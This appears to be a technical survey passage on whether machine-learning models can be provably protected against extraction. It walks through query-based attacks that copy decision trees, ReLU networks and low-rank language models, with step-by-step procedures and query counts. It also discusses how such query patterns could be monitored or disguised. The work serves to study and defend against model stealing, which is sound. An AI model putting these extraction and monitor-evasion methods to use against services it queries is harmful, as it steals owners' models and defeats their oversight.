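For a set S of input positions, the parity χ_S(x) is +1 if x has an even number of 1s in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. We write the model as a function f that outputs +1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs, which equals the share of inputs on which f and the parity agree minus the share on which they differ. The sum of f̂(S)·χ_S over all sets S equals f, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

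Take a tree with three inputs and four leaves. If x₁ = 0, the tree outputs x₂, and if x₁ = 1, it outputs x₃. The expression (1 + χ₁)/2 equals 1 when x₁ = 0 and 0 when x₁ = 1, while (1 − χ₁)/2 does the reverse. Therefore

f = ½(1 + χ₁)χ₂ + ½(1 − χ₁)χ₃ = ½χ₂ + ½χ₁₂ + ½χ₃ − ½χ₁₃,

where χ₁₂ is the parity of positions 1 and 2. Four sets have coefficients of size 1/2 and the other four have coefficient zero. On the input 010, the formula gives −½ − ½ + ½ − ½ = −1, which stands for label 1, as the tree requires.

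An attacker who does not know the tree has to find these four sets. With 1,000 inputs there are 2^1000 possible sets, so the algorithm handles them in groups. It first separates the sets that contain position 1 from those that do not, then splits each group by position 2, and so on. The weight of a group is the sum of the squared coefficients in it. If the attacker wants all coefficients of size θ or more, it can discard any group with weight below θ². Because the weights add up to 1, at most 1/θ² groups remain after each step.

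Membership queries let the attacker estimate a group's weight without listing its members. For the sets that contain position 1, the attacker draws random values for x₂ and x₃ and sends two inputs that share those values, choosing x₁ at random for each. It multiplies the two outputs and reverses the sign if the two values of x₁ differ. The average over many pairs approximates the weight.

In the example, when x₂ = x₃ the output does not depend on x₁, so the results +1 and −1 cancel. When x₂ and x₃ differ, changing x₁ changes the output, and the result is always +1. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 1/2. This equals the sum of the squared coefficients in the group, which contains two coefficients of size 1/2, each with square 1/4.

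The group without position 1 also has weight 1/2. Splitting both groups by position 2 gives four groups of weight 1/4, and splitting those by position 3 gives eight single sets, four with weight 1/4 and four with weight zero. With θ = 0.4, the attacker keeps only the four with weight 1/4. If the form had 997 more questions that the tree ignored, the attacker would keep at most six groups at each step, and the search would take at most 12,000 estimates.

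The method works for every small tree because the tree's large coefficients are enough to approximate it. A leaf at depth d contributes a product of d factors of the form (1 ± χ)/2. This product expands into 2^d terms, each of size 2^−d, so their sizes add up to 1. The absolute values of all the coefficients of a tree with s leaves therefore add up to at most s. The squares of the coefficients smaller than ε/s add up to at most (ε/s)·s = ε, so the attacker can ignore them. The attacker estimates the other coefficients, adds up their terms and predicts the sign of the total. Apart from errors in the estimates, this copy disagrees with the tree on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The running time is polynomial in the number of input variables, s and 1/ε.

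The attacker needs pairs of inputs that agree on a chosen block of positions, and random examples practically never contain such pairs. Two random forms with 1,000 yes/no questions give the same answer to about 500 of them. The first pairs in the search give the same answer to at least 999, so a monitor could easily recognise this particular algorithm.

The evidence that random examples are not enough is weaker than a proof. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2026) cites a lower bound of n^Ω(log n), meaning at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c > 0, for statistical-query algorithms, which use examples only to estimate averages. Other algorithms can sometimes do better. A small tree can compute the parity of log₂ n positions, which statistical-query algorithms have great difficulty finding, but an algorithm that solves linear equations can find them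 quickly from noiseless examples.

Lange and Qiao add that no algorithm can beat the bound if parities of a few positions are hard to learn from noisy labels. They state this for agnostic learning, in which the learner must do nearly as well as the best tree even when no tree fits the labels exactly. An owner whose service returns a tree's exact answers needs a class that is hard to learn even without noise.

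The 20-question service is a candidate. It belongs to a family of models with log₂ n positions in each of the two groups, which Bogdanov and Rosen attribute to Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton. Blum and colleagues conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm given random examples can predict such a model's answers noticeably better than guessing. The best algorithms that Bogdanov and Rosen cite take n^Ω(log n) time. A security proof for such a service would depend on this conjecture.

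It would also depend on the uniform distribution. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns small decision trees from uniformly random examples. They mention such algorithms for certain product distributions, where the input bits are independent but 0 and 1 need not be equally likely. In the 20-question service, for example, a bias makes single answers informative. If clients answer "yes" to each question 75% of the time, changing the answer to one of the 11 parity questions shifts the probability of output 1 by about 0.09 percentage points. An attacker could find all 11 by counting how often each answer occurs with output 1 over roughly a hundred million random forms.

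That is far more than the 100,000 forms the service allows. But the parity group has only about log₂ n questions, so the shift shrinks at most polynomially in n. A proof for the whole family of services would fail under this bias.

### Neural networks

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output z when their input z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can compute a threshold. For a whole number z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 if z is negative. A ReLU network of constant depth can therefore compute whatever a constant-depth threshold circuit with whole-number weights computes. Bogdanov and Rosen report that such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions if either of two standard cryptographic problems, decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors, is hard. Under that assumption, some shallow ReLU networks cannot be copied efficiently by querying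 them on inputs of 0s and 1s.

If a service accepts real numbers, an attacker could send 0.5 where the designer expected 0 or 1, and the proof for pseudorandom functions does not cover the answer. To fix this, the network can round each input to 0 or 1 first, and output zero whenever an input is too close to the rounding boundary. Anyone with access to the original function can then work out the network's answer to any real-valued query, so such queries give the attacker nothing new.

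Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, used a construction of this general kind to extend hardness from yes/no inputs to Gaussian inputs. One of their results gives lower bounds for learning ReLU networks of constant depth with label queries, where the learner chooses real-valued inputs and receives the network's outputs.

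For random examples, they reduced the depth to two hidden layers. They assume the hardness of learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors in which rounding replaces random noise. The networks have weights of polynomial size, and the labels contain no noise. The theorem rules out only copies whose error is below some small, though not negligible, level. An owner who wants to prevent copies with 5% error would need to check that this level is above 5% before relying on the theorem.

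It was less clear whether networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn. Chen and colleagues cite earlier lower bounds for a restricted kind of statistical-query algorithm, and a proof by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes that polynomially many general statistical queries are enough to learn any family of networks that satisfies a simple condition. Adding a layer can therefore change which proofs are available. Hardness for one family of networks also does not imply hardness for all networks of the same depth, since some algorithms can extract many ReLU networks from chosen queries.

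### Models that come from training

In all these hardness proofs, the model contains a random secret, such as a key. A commercial model comes from training, which suggests an objection. The owner found the model by running an efficient algorithm on labelled examples, so an attacker could apparently copy it by running the same algorithm on examples labelled by the model. If so, no efficiently trained model could be hard to learn. A proof against all polynomial-time attackers cannot assume that this attacker lacks the computing power, since it has to allow at least as much computation as the owner used.

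The definitions that Kearns and Valiant use show a gap in this argument. These definitions separate the target class, whose members the learner can reliably approximate, from the hypothesis class, the set of functions it may output. The hypothesis class is often larger. Suppose the true labels follow some function c in the target class, and training produces a model f that approximates c. The attacker has to learn f, which may lie outside the target class, in which case the training algorithm's guarantee does not cover it.

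This gap gives little protection to an accurate model. Suppose f disagrees with c on 2% of inputs, and the attacker trains an equally accurate model g. Then f and g disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so the attacker wins if the threshold is 5%. Because f labels the attacker's examples, 2% of them are wrong as labels for c. The attacker therefore needs a training method that tolerates wrong labels, which ordinary PAC learning does not guarantee but practical methods often provide. With a threshold of 1%, the attacker would also have to reproduce most of f's mistakes, which may depend on the owner's data and on random choices during training.

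The objection is therefore strong when anyone could learn the task from random examples, but it can fail when the owner had something that attackers lack. The clearest example is secret randomness. A program that draws a random key s and outputs F_s runs in polynomial time, yet no efficient attacker can copy the result, so an efficiently produced model need not be efficiently learnable. This does not show that ordinary trained models are hard to copy, because none of the theorems above concerns the distribution of models that ordinary training produces.

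An owner may also have had better access to the data than its customers. Canetti and Karchmer describe a biologist who wants to predict whether a molecule will bind to a certain protein, and who can choose which molecules to test. Each experiment is a membership query to the true rule for binding. If that rule were a decision tree of polynomial size over uniformly distributed molecular features, the biologist could learn it efficiently with the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm and then sell predictions. A customer who saw predictions only for random molecules would face a learning problem with no known efficient solution. But if customers could choose the molecules, they could use the same algorithm on the prediction service, so the biologist would have a reason to monitor queries.

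## Checking the class against known extraction algorithms

Before writing a proof, an owner should check whether anyone has published an efficient extractor for the chosen class. If someone has, a model from that class cannot be secure without a monitor. The two most studied families are ReLU networks, which researchers have extracted in experiments, and low-rank language models, for which there is an extraction theorem.

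### How switching points reveal weights

Each neuron in a ReLU network applies the ReLU function to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it is off whenever that sum is negative. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with its input. The slopes change only at inputs where some neuron's sum crosses zero, and the size of the change depends on that neuron's weights.

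For example, suppose the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5).

At the input (1, 1) the first neuron's sum is zero. The slopes of f in x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 1 on the side where this neuron is off, and 7 and −2 on the side where it is on. The difference is (6, −3), which is three times the neuron's weights (2, −1). The attacker cannot separate the factor 3 from the weights but does not need to, because doubling a neuron's weights and constant and halving the factor in front of it leaves f unchanged. The attacker can then find the constant from the fact that the sum is zero at (1, 1).

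The attacker cannot tell from the slopes which side of the switching point is active. For every z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so a neuron with input −z would produce the same change of slope, and the rest of the network could supply the missing term z. The attacker therefore recovers each neuron's weights up to sign first, and then has to find the signs. Guessing all the signs in a layer of 64 neurons could take 2^64 attempts.

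The surface on which a second-layer neuron switches is bent in the space of inputs, because first-layer neurons switch along the way, but it is flat in the space of first-layer outputs. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can compute those outputs and repeat the method on the second layer, and so on through the network. Errors in one layer carry over to all later ones.

### Attacks that use the raw outputs

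Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov developed this approach in 2020 for services that return the network's raw numerical outputs. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026), the attack was about a million (2^20) times more accurate than an earlier one and used a hundredth as many queries. It recovers the unsigned weights in polynomial time. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attack also finds the signs efficiently when the layers become narrower, because the attacker can then choose an input that changes one neuron's sum and no other sum in its layer. If the output stays the same, the neuron is off. For networks with widening layers, the attack guesses the signs by brute force, which takes exponential time.

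Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the guessing with three faster methods. One of them, the neuron wiggle, starts at a switching point and changes the input slightly in the direction that most affects the target neuron. If the target's sum changes by Δ, the sums of the other d − 1 neurons in the layer typically change by about Δ/√d each. The squares of these changes add up to nearly Δ². On the active side the target contributes another Δ², so the total change is about √2 times as large as on the inactive side. Later layers can hide this difference at any one point, so the attacker takes a vote over many points. The paper demonstrated sign recovery on a network that classified small colour images, with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons.

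Their method runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons, but it does not succeed on every network. Chen and colleagues report that Foerster and others later found that the wiggle often gets some signs wrong, and that sampling more points does not reliably help. Chen and colleagues also found that the differential method for recovering unsigned weights fails on highly expansive networks, whose layers widen sharply. A model's owner cannot rely on either failure for protection, because another algorithm may not fail in the same way.

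*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Amit Daniely and Elad Granot that gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for extracting three-layer ReLU networks from membership queries.

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Liu and colleagues removed this assumption for convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at many positions in an image. Each convolutional neuron reads only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero, and the pattern of zeros gives the size and spacing of the patches. On a small network with two convolutional layers and raw outputs, the complete attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. A security claim should not depend on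 a secret architecture, because the attack recovered the architecture from queries it needed anyway.

### Attacks that use only labels

A service that returns only labels hides the slopes, but the attacker can still find the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, used the shape of this boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe the procedure:

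1. The attacker takes two random inputs with different labels and searches the line between them, by repeated halving, for a point on the boundary.
2. It moves along the boundary in a straight line. The boundary is flat until some neuron switches, and there it bends.
3. On each side of the bend, the attacker changes one input at a time and searches for the boundary again, which gives the boundary's tilt.
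4. It collects many bends, groups those that belong to the same neuron, and computes the neuron's unsigned weights.

With three inputs, the boundary is a surface made of flat facets. If two facets meet where a first-layer neuron switches, their shared edge lies in the plane where that neuron's sum is zero. Two different edges from the same neuron determine this plane, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

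To find a sign, the attacker starts at a bend and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the active side, because the target neuron's output also changes there. The tendency is weak, so the attacker needs about 100 bends for each neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later layers.

Carlini and colleagues argued that the whole attack runs in polynomial time, but in their experiments on trained networks they read the boundary's tilt and the neurons' states from inside the network, as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out. A later demonstration used only labels, but its target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The network's weight vectors were perpendicular to one another, which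 makes the signs much easier to find.

### The dispute over polynomial time

The 2025 paper by Ito and colleagues challenged the attack's claimed running time. The attack can recover a neuron only if it finds inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. Some neurons, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, are on for almost every input. If a neuron is off for one input in a billion, an attacker with a million queries will probably never see it switch.

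To find out how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on images of digits and clothing. In each layer they found the neuron that was least often on and the one that was least often off. The probability that the first was on and the probability that the second was off both fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each neuron was proportional to how often it switched. The number of queries needed to recover every neuron would therefore grow exponentially with depth.

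Neurons that are almost always off cause little trouble, since they contribute nothing to the output, but a persistent neuron affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues omitted a persistent neuron from the ninth layer, the weights they recovered for the tenth were slightly wrong, and after a while collecting more bends stopped improving them.

They also proposed a repair that leaves out the ReLU step of persistent neurons, those that are always on. Such a neuron passes its sum through unchanged, so the next layer receives a linear function of the neuron's inputs, and the attacker can recover this combined effect from switching points in that layer. If n persistent and m inactive neurons each change state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 100 such neurons and an ε of one in a million, the copy errs on at most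 one input in 10,000.

For a security claim, this repair matters more than the exponential bound. The bound applies to recovering every neuron, but a soundness condition has to rule out any copy with low error, and an attacker who accepts a small error can ignore the rarest switches. So even if the bound is correct for every deep network, it does not establish the soundness condition.

Ito and colleagues tested the repair only on individual layers and assumed that the attacker can locate bends without numerical error. They also used random inputs drawn from a normal distribution to measure how often neurons switch. A neuron that almost never switches with such inputs might switch often with a bank's loan applications, and the copy would then be wrong more often on those applications.

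### Results from September 2026

Two papers from September 2026 improved the recovery of signs. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the two facets that meet at a bend. A facet's tilt is the vector sum of contributions from all the active neurons, so on average this vector is longer on the side where the target neuron is active. The attacker can take a vote over many bends without walking along the boundary. In the deeper layers of one network, about 70% of single votes were right, compared with about 53% for the older method. Tang and colleagues then used the most reliable votes to simplify a system of equations that gives the remaining signs.

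Ito and colleagues (2026) use a similar asymmetry. They compare the direction of each facet's tilt with the direction of the neuron's unsigned weights, reusing bends the attacker has already collected. With 50 bends per neuron, their method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, while the older method found 337. They then carried out what they describe as the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone.

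| Source | Network | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 192 inputs, 8 hidden layers of 64 | About 2.4 billion (estimated), for the signs only | All 512 signs |
| Tang and colleagues | 64 inputs, 3 hidden layers of 96 and one of 32 | About 440 million, for the signs only | All 320 signs |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 16 | About 5.3 billion | Copies agree on 98.5% and 100% of inputs |
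| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 16 | About 106 billion | Copies agree on 99.9% and 99.7% of inputs |

With the older method, Tang and colleagues would have had to try up to 2^52 combinations of signs on the first network and 2^82 on the second. Their method removes this exponential step, but their experiments assume that the attacker already has all earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the current one. Persistent neurons obstruct recovery of those weights, so the new results do not resolve the 2025 objection.

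The complete extractions do not answer that question either, because no persistent neurons turned up in the networks of four and six hidden layers. The six-layer networks took twenty times as many queries as the four-layer ones, mainly because Ito and colleagues collected 400,000 bends for the deeper networks and 20,000 for the shallower ones. Two depths are too few to show whether the number of queries grows polynomially or exponentially with depth.

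These attacks need many queries for such small targets. At 1,000 queries a second, 5.3 billion queries take two months and 106 billion take more than three years. The smaller network has only 13,546 weights and constants. If each takes 32 bits, the bound for PAC learning implies that about 30 million random examples are enough to determine a copy with 1% error. The bound does not cover the time needed to find that copy, but an owner should not assume that an approximate copy requires billions of queries. Ordinary training on the service's answers may need far fewer.

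The agreement figures may not hold for real images, because Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, not on images of digits or clothing. Their attack left out neurons that were on for at most 1% of the noise inputs, and some of those neurons might be on more often for real images.

All these attacks send queries that honest clients would rarely send. To measure the boundary's tilt, for example, an attacker sends long runs of almost identical inputs that differ in one coordinate. The attacks therefore show that small trained ReLU networks are unsafe behind an open interface, but not that they are unsafe when queries are monitored. An owner of such a network would need a monitor, and the security proof would have to cover attackers who disguise their queries.

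### Numerical precision

The extraction papers assume that the network computes with high precision, usually 64-bit floating-point numbers. This precision matters because an attacker measures a slope by changing an input by a small step h and dividing the change in the output by h. The step must be small enough that no neuron switches, but a small step magnifies rounding errors.

Suppose the output is near 8 and h is 0.01. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, so rounding can change the measured slope by almost 0.8. In the 64-bit format, rounding can change it by only about 2 × 10^−13. The attacker uses the recovered weights of each layer to attack the next, so errors accumulate with depth.

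Abad and colleagues studied how to reduce these errors when a service returns several raw outputs. When one neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to the same weights. Each output therefore gives another noisy measurement of those weights, and the attacker can combine the measurements without extra queries. Combining them improved weight recovery most clearly with 32-bit arithmetic. Further refinements required testing whether two inputs lie in the same linear region. At low precision that test can fail, which can make the estimates worse.

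Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) study extraction from power measurements in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* and conclude that the query attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks in their experiments. Many commercial networks also run at low precision, so an owner may reasonably conclude that the published attacks would not recover the network's exact weights.

But this evidence covers only particular algorithms and does not bound what other attackers can do. Low precision even helps an attacker in one respect, because storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the length of the model's description and so roughly halves the number of random examples that determine an approximate copy. A proof based on low precision would need a reduction showing that any extractor for the rounded network could be used to solve a hard problem.

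### Why the attacks do not contradict the hardness proofs

Some shallow ReLU networks are hard to copy even for attackers who choose their queries, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Known attacks extract ReLU networks with many layers, apparently in polynomial time, but both results can be true because they concern different networks.

The networks in the hardness proofs have weights designed to contain a secret key. In the construction that rounds its inputs to 0 or 1, the neurons that contain the key switch only near the rounding boundary, where the network outputs zero. An attacker who measures slopes therefore learns about the rounding but nothing about the key. The extraction attacks assume that every important neuron has switching points that the attacker can reach and observe, and that these points supply enough independent equations to determine the weights. Many trained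 networks seem to satisfy these non-degeneracy conditions, but a designer can build networks that do not.

How hard a network is to copy depends on the attacker's access to the model as well as the network's depth. Two hidden layers are enough for a hardness proof when the learner receives only random examples. Daniely and Granot's algorithm extracts three-layer networks, which also have two hidden layers, but it chooses its own queries.

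The permitted inputs also matter. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker may send any real numbers. If a service accepts only yes/no answers as input, an attacker cannot take the small steps that their method needs. A network that computes a pseudorandom function on such inputs remains secure, but a network trained on a questionnaire might still be easy to copy by other means, such as the search for large Fourier coefficients that works on decision trees.

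An owner cannot cite a hardness theorem for "ReLU networks" as proof that a particular trained network is secure, because the theorem concerns the hardest members of the class. Likewise, an attack on a few trained networks does not show that the whole class is easy to extract.

### Language models of low rank

Learning theorists can treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens (words or word fragments). *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an attacker can efficiently copy any such distribution if its rank is low. The attacker makes *conditional queries*, in which it supplies the beginning of a sequence, called a history, and receives a continuation sampled from the model. This resembles sending a prompt and receiving a completion.

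Rank is defined using a table for each position t. The table has one column for each possible history of t tokens and one row for each possible continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation after that history. The table's rank is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. The distribution has rank at most S if the table at every position has rank at most S.

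Suppose a model can write only the tokens a and b. Before it starts, it picks one of two hidden styles with equal probability. In the first style each token is a with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.2. After any history, the distribution of future tokens is a mixture of the two styles, and the history determines only the proportions. The probability of the first style is about 95% after aa, 36% after ab and 1.5% after bb. The column for ab is therefore about 37% of the column for aa plus 63% of the column for bb. The same holds for longer histories, so the rank is 2 at every position, although the number of histories doubles with each token.

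This model is a simple hidden Markov model, which moves among hidden states and produces a token from each one. Liu and Moitra note that any hidden Markov model with S hidden states has rank at most S. Such models can encode noisy parities, so researchers believe some are hard to learn from random samples. Conditional queries remove this difficulty, as membership queries do for the parity problem itself.

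By the theorem, an algorithm can copy a distribution of rank S over sequences of T tokens from an alphabet of size O to within distance η, with probability at least 1 − η. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The distance is total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced this kind of query for language models, but their earlier algorithm required an additional condition that not all low-rank distributions satisfy.

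The algorithm describes the model compactly by storing, at each position, at most about S histories whose columns can produce all the others. In the example, aa and bb are a good pair because the column for ab needs only weights between 0 and 1. If the attacker stored aa and ab instead, the column for bb would be 1.58 times the column for ab minus 0.58 times the column for aa, and the larger weight would magnify errors. Liu and Moitra keep all the weights small by using a set called a barycentric spanner.

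For each stored history, the attacker also estimates the next-token probabilities and the weights that express each one-token extension in terms of the histories stored for the next position. It can then generate text one token at a time by using the current weights to compute the next-token probabilities, drawing a token and updating the weights. The attacker never has to store the full table, which has exponentially many entries.

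Small errors can grow at every update. If each step multiplied the error by 1.1, a sequence of 1,000 tokens would multiply it by about 10^41. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimisation problem after each step to replace the estimate with the closest permitted one, measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). Unlike total variation distance, this measure has a property that stops the corrections from compounding the error.

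The theorem does not determine the rank of a commercial language model. Such models are usually transformers, whose next token can depend on the history in complicated ways, so their rank could be enormous. Even if the rank is moderate, the attack might not be practical, because a number of steps polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text can still be far too many to run. The theorem also does not cover a competitor who wants only useful answers and trains another model on the service's outputs.

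An owner can still use the result to test a proposed class. If the class consists of distributions of polynomial rank, and clients may send any history and receive sampled continuations, then the open interface cannot be proved secure. The theorem also implies that secure models must have high rank. For example, a model that writes a random string x followed by F_s(x), where F_s is a pseudorandom function with secret key s, cannot have polynomial rank. If it did, the extractor could learn to produce new strings with their correct values, which would break the pseudorandom function.

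High rank alone does not make a model secure. A model that writes k random bits and then repeats them has rank 2^k at the midpoint, because each of the 2^k histories has a different continuation. Yet anyone can copy it after noticing that the second half repeats the first.

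## Choosing the hardness assumption

A class of models that resists the known extraction algorithms may still be easy to copy by an undiscovered method, so a security proof has to start from an unproved assumption. The owner should choose the weakest assumption that implies security, because a weaker statement is less likely to turn out false. P ≠ NP is among the weakest candidates, since almost every other assumption in cryptography implies it, but nobody has derived security against extraction from it, and there is good evidence that the usual kinds of reduction cannot do so.

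### Worst-case and average-case hardness

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008), in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, study "Learning is Hard", the assumption that no efficient PAC learner exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can compute everything a fast program can. It is a worst-case assumption, meaning that every efficient learner fails on some function with some distribution of inputs, but the function may differ from learner to learner. An owner deploys a model before knowing which algorithm an attacker will use, so the owner needs a way to draw a single model that defeats all efficient algorithms with high probability.

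The input distribution causes a similar problem. Applebaum and colleagues point out that learning might be hard only for distributions that no efficient procedure can sample. Such hardness would not help an owner whose clients' inputs come from a process that a computer could simulate.

The soundness condition avoids both problems by fixing the input distribution and drawing the model at random. But this makes it a much stronger statement, which implies that one-way functions exist. Suppose an efficient procedure turns a random string s into the owner's model f_s, and another turns random strings r₁, …, r_m into inputs x₁, …, x_m. Then the function that maps (s, r₁, …, r_m) to the inputs and their labels f_s(x₁), …, f_s(x_m) is easy to compute. Anyone who could invert it could use m random examples to find a string s′ whose model gives the same labels. If m is large enough, the PAC learning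 bound implies that f_s′ is very likely a close copy of the owner's model. A complete defence gives attackers these examples, so if it is also sound, the function must be hard to invert.

Proving soundness from P ≠ NP would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP implies one-way functions exist. Nanashima (2023), in *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland*, describes proving this implication as one of the most important challenges in the field. The title refers to two possibilities that Russell Impagliazzo named in 1995. In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all of them are easy on average. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. Nobody has ruled out either, and deriving one-way functions from P ≠ NP would require ruling out both.

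### Proper and improper learning

P ≠ NP is not known to imply even the worst-case assumption. The NP-hardness results for learning mostly concern *proper* learning, in which the learner's output must belong to the same class as the target function. An extractor does *improper* learning, since any accurate program will serve as a copy.

Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant published a result of this kind in 1988, for formulas that join three AND-clauses with OR. Their reduction starts from an NP-complete problem: deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For a network of n points, the reduction creates labelled examples of n bits each:

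- For each point i, an example with label 1 has a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere.
- For each line between points i and j, an example with label 0 has 0s in positions i and j and 1s elsewhere.

A formula with three AND-clauses fits all these examples exactly when three colours are enough. A colouring gives a formula with one clause for each colour, containing the variables of all points that do not have that colour. The example for a red point satisfies the red clause, because that clause omits the only variable equal to 0. The example for a line fails every clause, because its ends have different colours and each clause contains at least one of the two variables equal to 0. For a triangle, the formula is (x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂). An efficient proper learner, run on these examples with a small enough error, would therefore solve the colouring problem.

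An extractor can avoid the difficulty by writing its copy in another form. Multiplying out the formula gives an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or their negations. With 100 variables, there are only about 8 million ordered choices of three variables or negations. The extractor starts with the AND of all such clauses and deletes every clause that is false on an example with label 1. This takes polynomial time and, with enough examples, gives an accurate copy. The copy may not convert back into three AND-clauses, so it doesn't provide a colouring.

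Some NP-hardness results apply even to learners that may output hypotheses outside the target class. Applebaum and colleagues cite a proof that learning the AND of two linear classifiers is NP-hard even if the learner may output the AND of any constant number of them. The proof does not rule out an efficient extractor that outputs a neural network instead, although nobody knew of an efficient improper learner for this class. According to *Computational Complexity of Learning Efficiently Generatable Pure States* (2024), the NP-hardness of improper learning was still an open question.

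### Consequences of a proof from P ≠ NP

A reduction that bases the hardness of learning on P ≠ NP would have to solve an NP-complete problem given any efficient learner for circuits. Applebaum and colleagues show that the consequences of such a reduction depend on how it uses the learner.

| Type of reduction | How it uses the learner | Consequence for an NP-complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Karp | Produces one source of labelled examples and asks only whether an efficient function predicts the labels | The polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level |
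| Fully non-adaptive | Chooses all sources of examples in advance, and evaluates the learner's outputs only on inputs it has also chosen in advance | The same collapse |
| Bounded adaptivity | Uses the learner in a constant number of rounds, and may inspect the code of its outputs | If any NP problem is hard on average, one-way functions exist |
| Fully adaptive | Uses the learner in a number of rounds that grows with the problem | None known |

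The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly general classes of problem. NP, on the first level, contains questions of the form "is there an x with this easily checked property?" The second level adds questions such as "is there an x that has the property for every y?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, further alternations would add no new problems, which most researchers consider implausible. All the NP-hardness proofs for learning that Applebaum and colleagues knew of used Karp reductions, so the method that works for proper learning is very unlikely to work for extraction.

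A reduction with bounded adaptivity would have a different consequence, one that many researchers would welcome. It would rule out Pessiland, which would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. Applebaum and colleagues therefore show that finding such a reduction would be at least as hard as ruling out Pessiland, but not that it is impossible.

Their proof replaces the learner with an algorithm that inverts functions. Take a reduction that decides whether a logical formula z is satisfiable by using the learner once. The reduction supplies the learner's examples through an efficient sampler, a program that turns random bits r into an input X(r) and a label Y(r). If one-way functions do not exist, there is another way to predict the label of an input x:

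1. Find random bits r′ for which X(r′) = x.
2. Output Y(r′).

If some function f determines the labels, then Y(r′) = f(X(r′)) = f(x), so the prediction is correct even if r′ differs from the bits that produced x.

For example, suppose the sampler multiplies two random primes and labels the product 1 if the smaller prime ends in 7. It turns 17 and 59 into the input 1,003 with label 1. Predicting such labels from examples alone looks difficult, but anyone who can factor the product can recover the primes and compute the label.

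The reduction works equally well with these predictions and with a learner's, so it can still decide whether z is satisfiable. But without one-way functions, inversion is guaranteed only for most random z. The argument therefore shows only how to solve the NP problem on average, so it rules out Pessiland but does not prove that P = NP. For fully non-adaptive reductions, Applebaum and colleagues combine this argument with earlier work on one-way functions to obtain the collapse.

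The proof handles several rounds by replacing the learner in one round at a time, and each replacement can raise the running time to a higher power. If each replacement squared it, a running time of n would become n^1024 after ten rounds. That is still polynomial, but if the number of rounds grew with n, the running time would exceed every polynomial. This is why fully adaptive reductions remain possible.

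These results concern only what certain methods can prove. They do not show that P ≠ NP fails to imply "Learning is Hard". If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally believe, then learning is hard and the implication is trivially true. The results also hold for agnostic learning, where NP-hardness might have seemed easier to prove.

### Other worst-case assumptions

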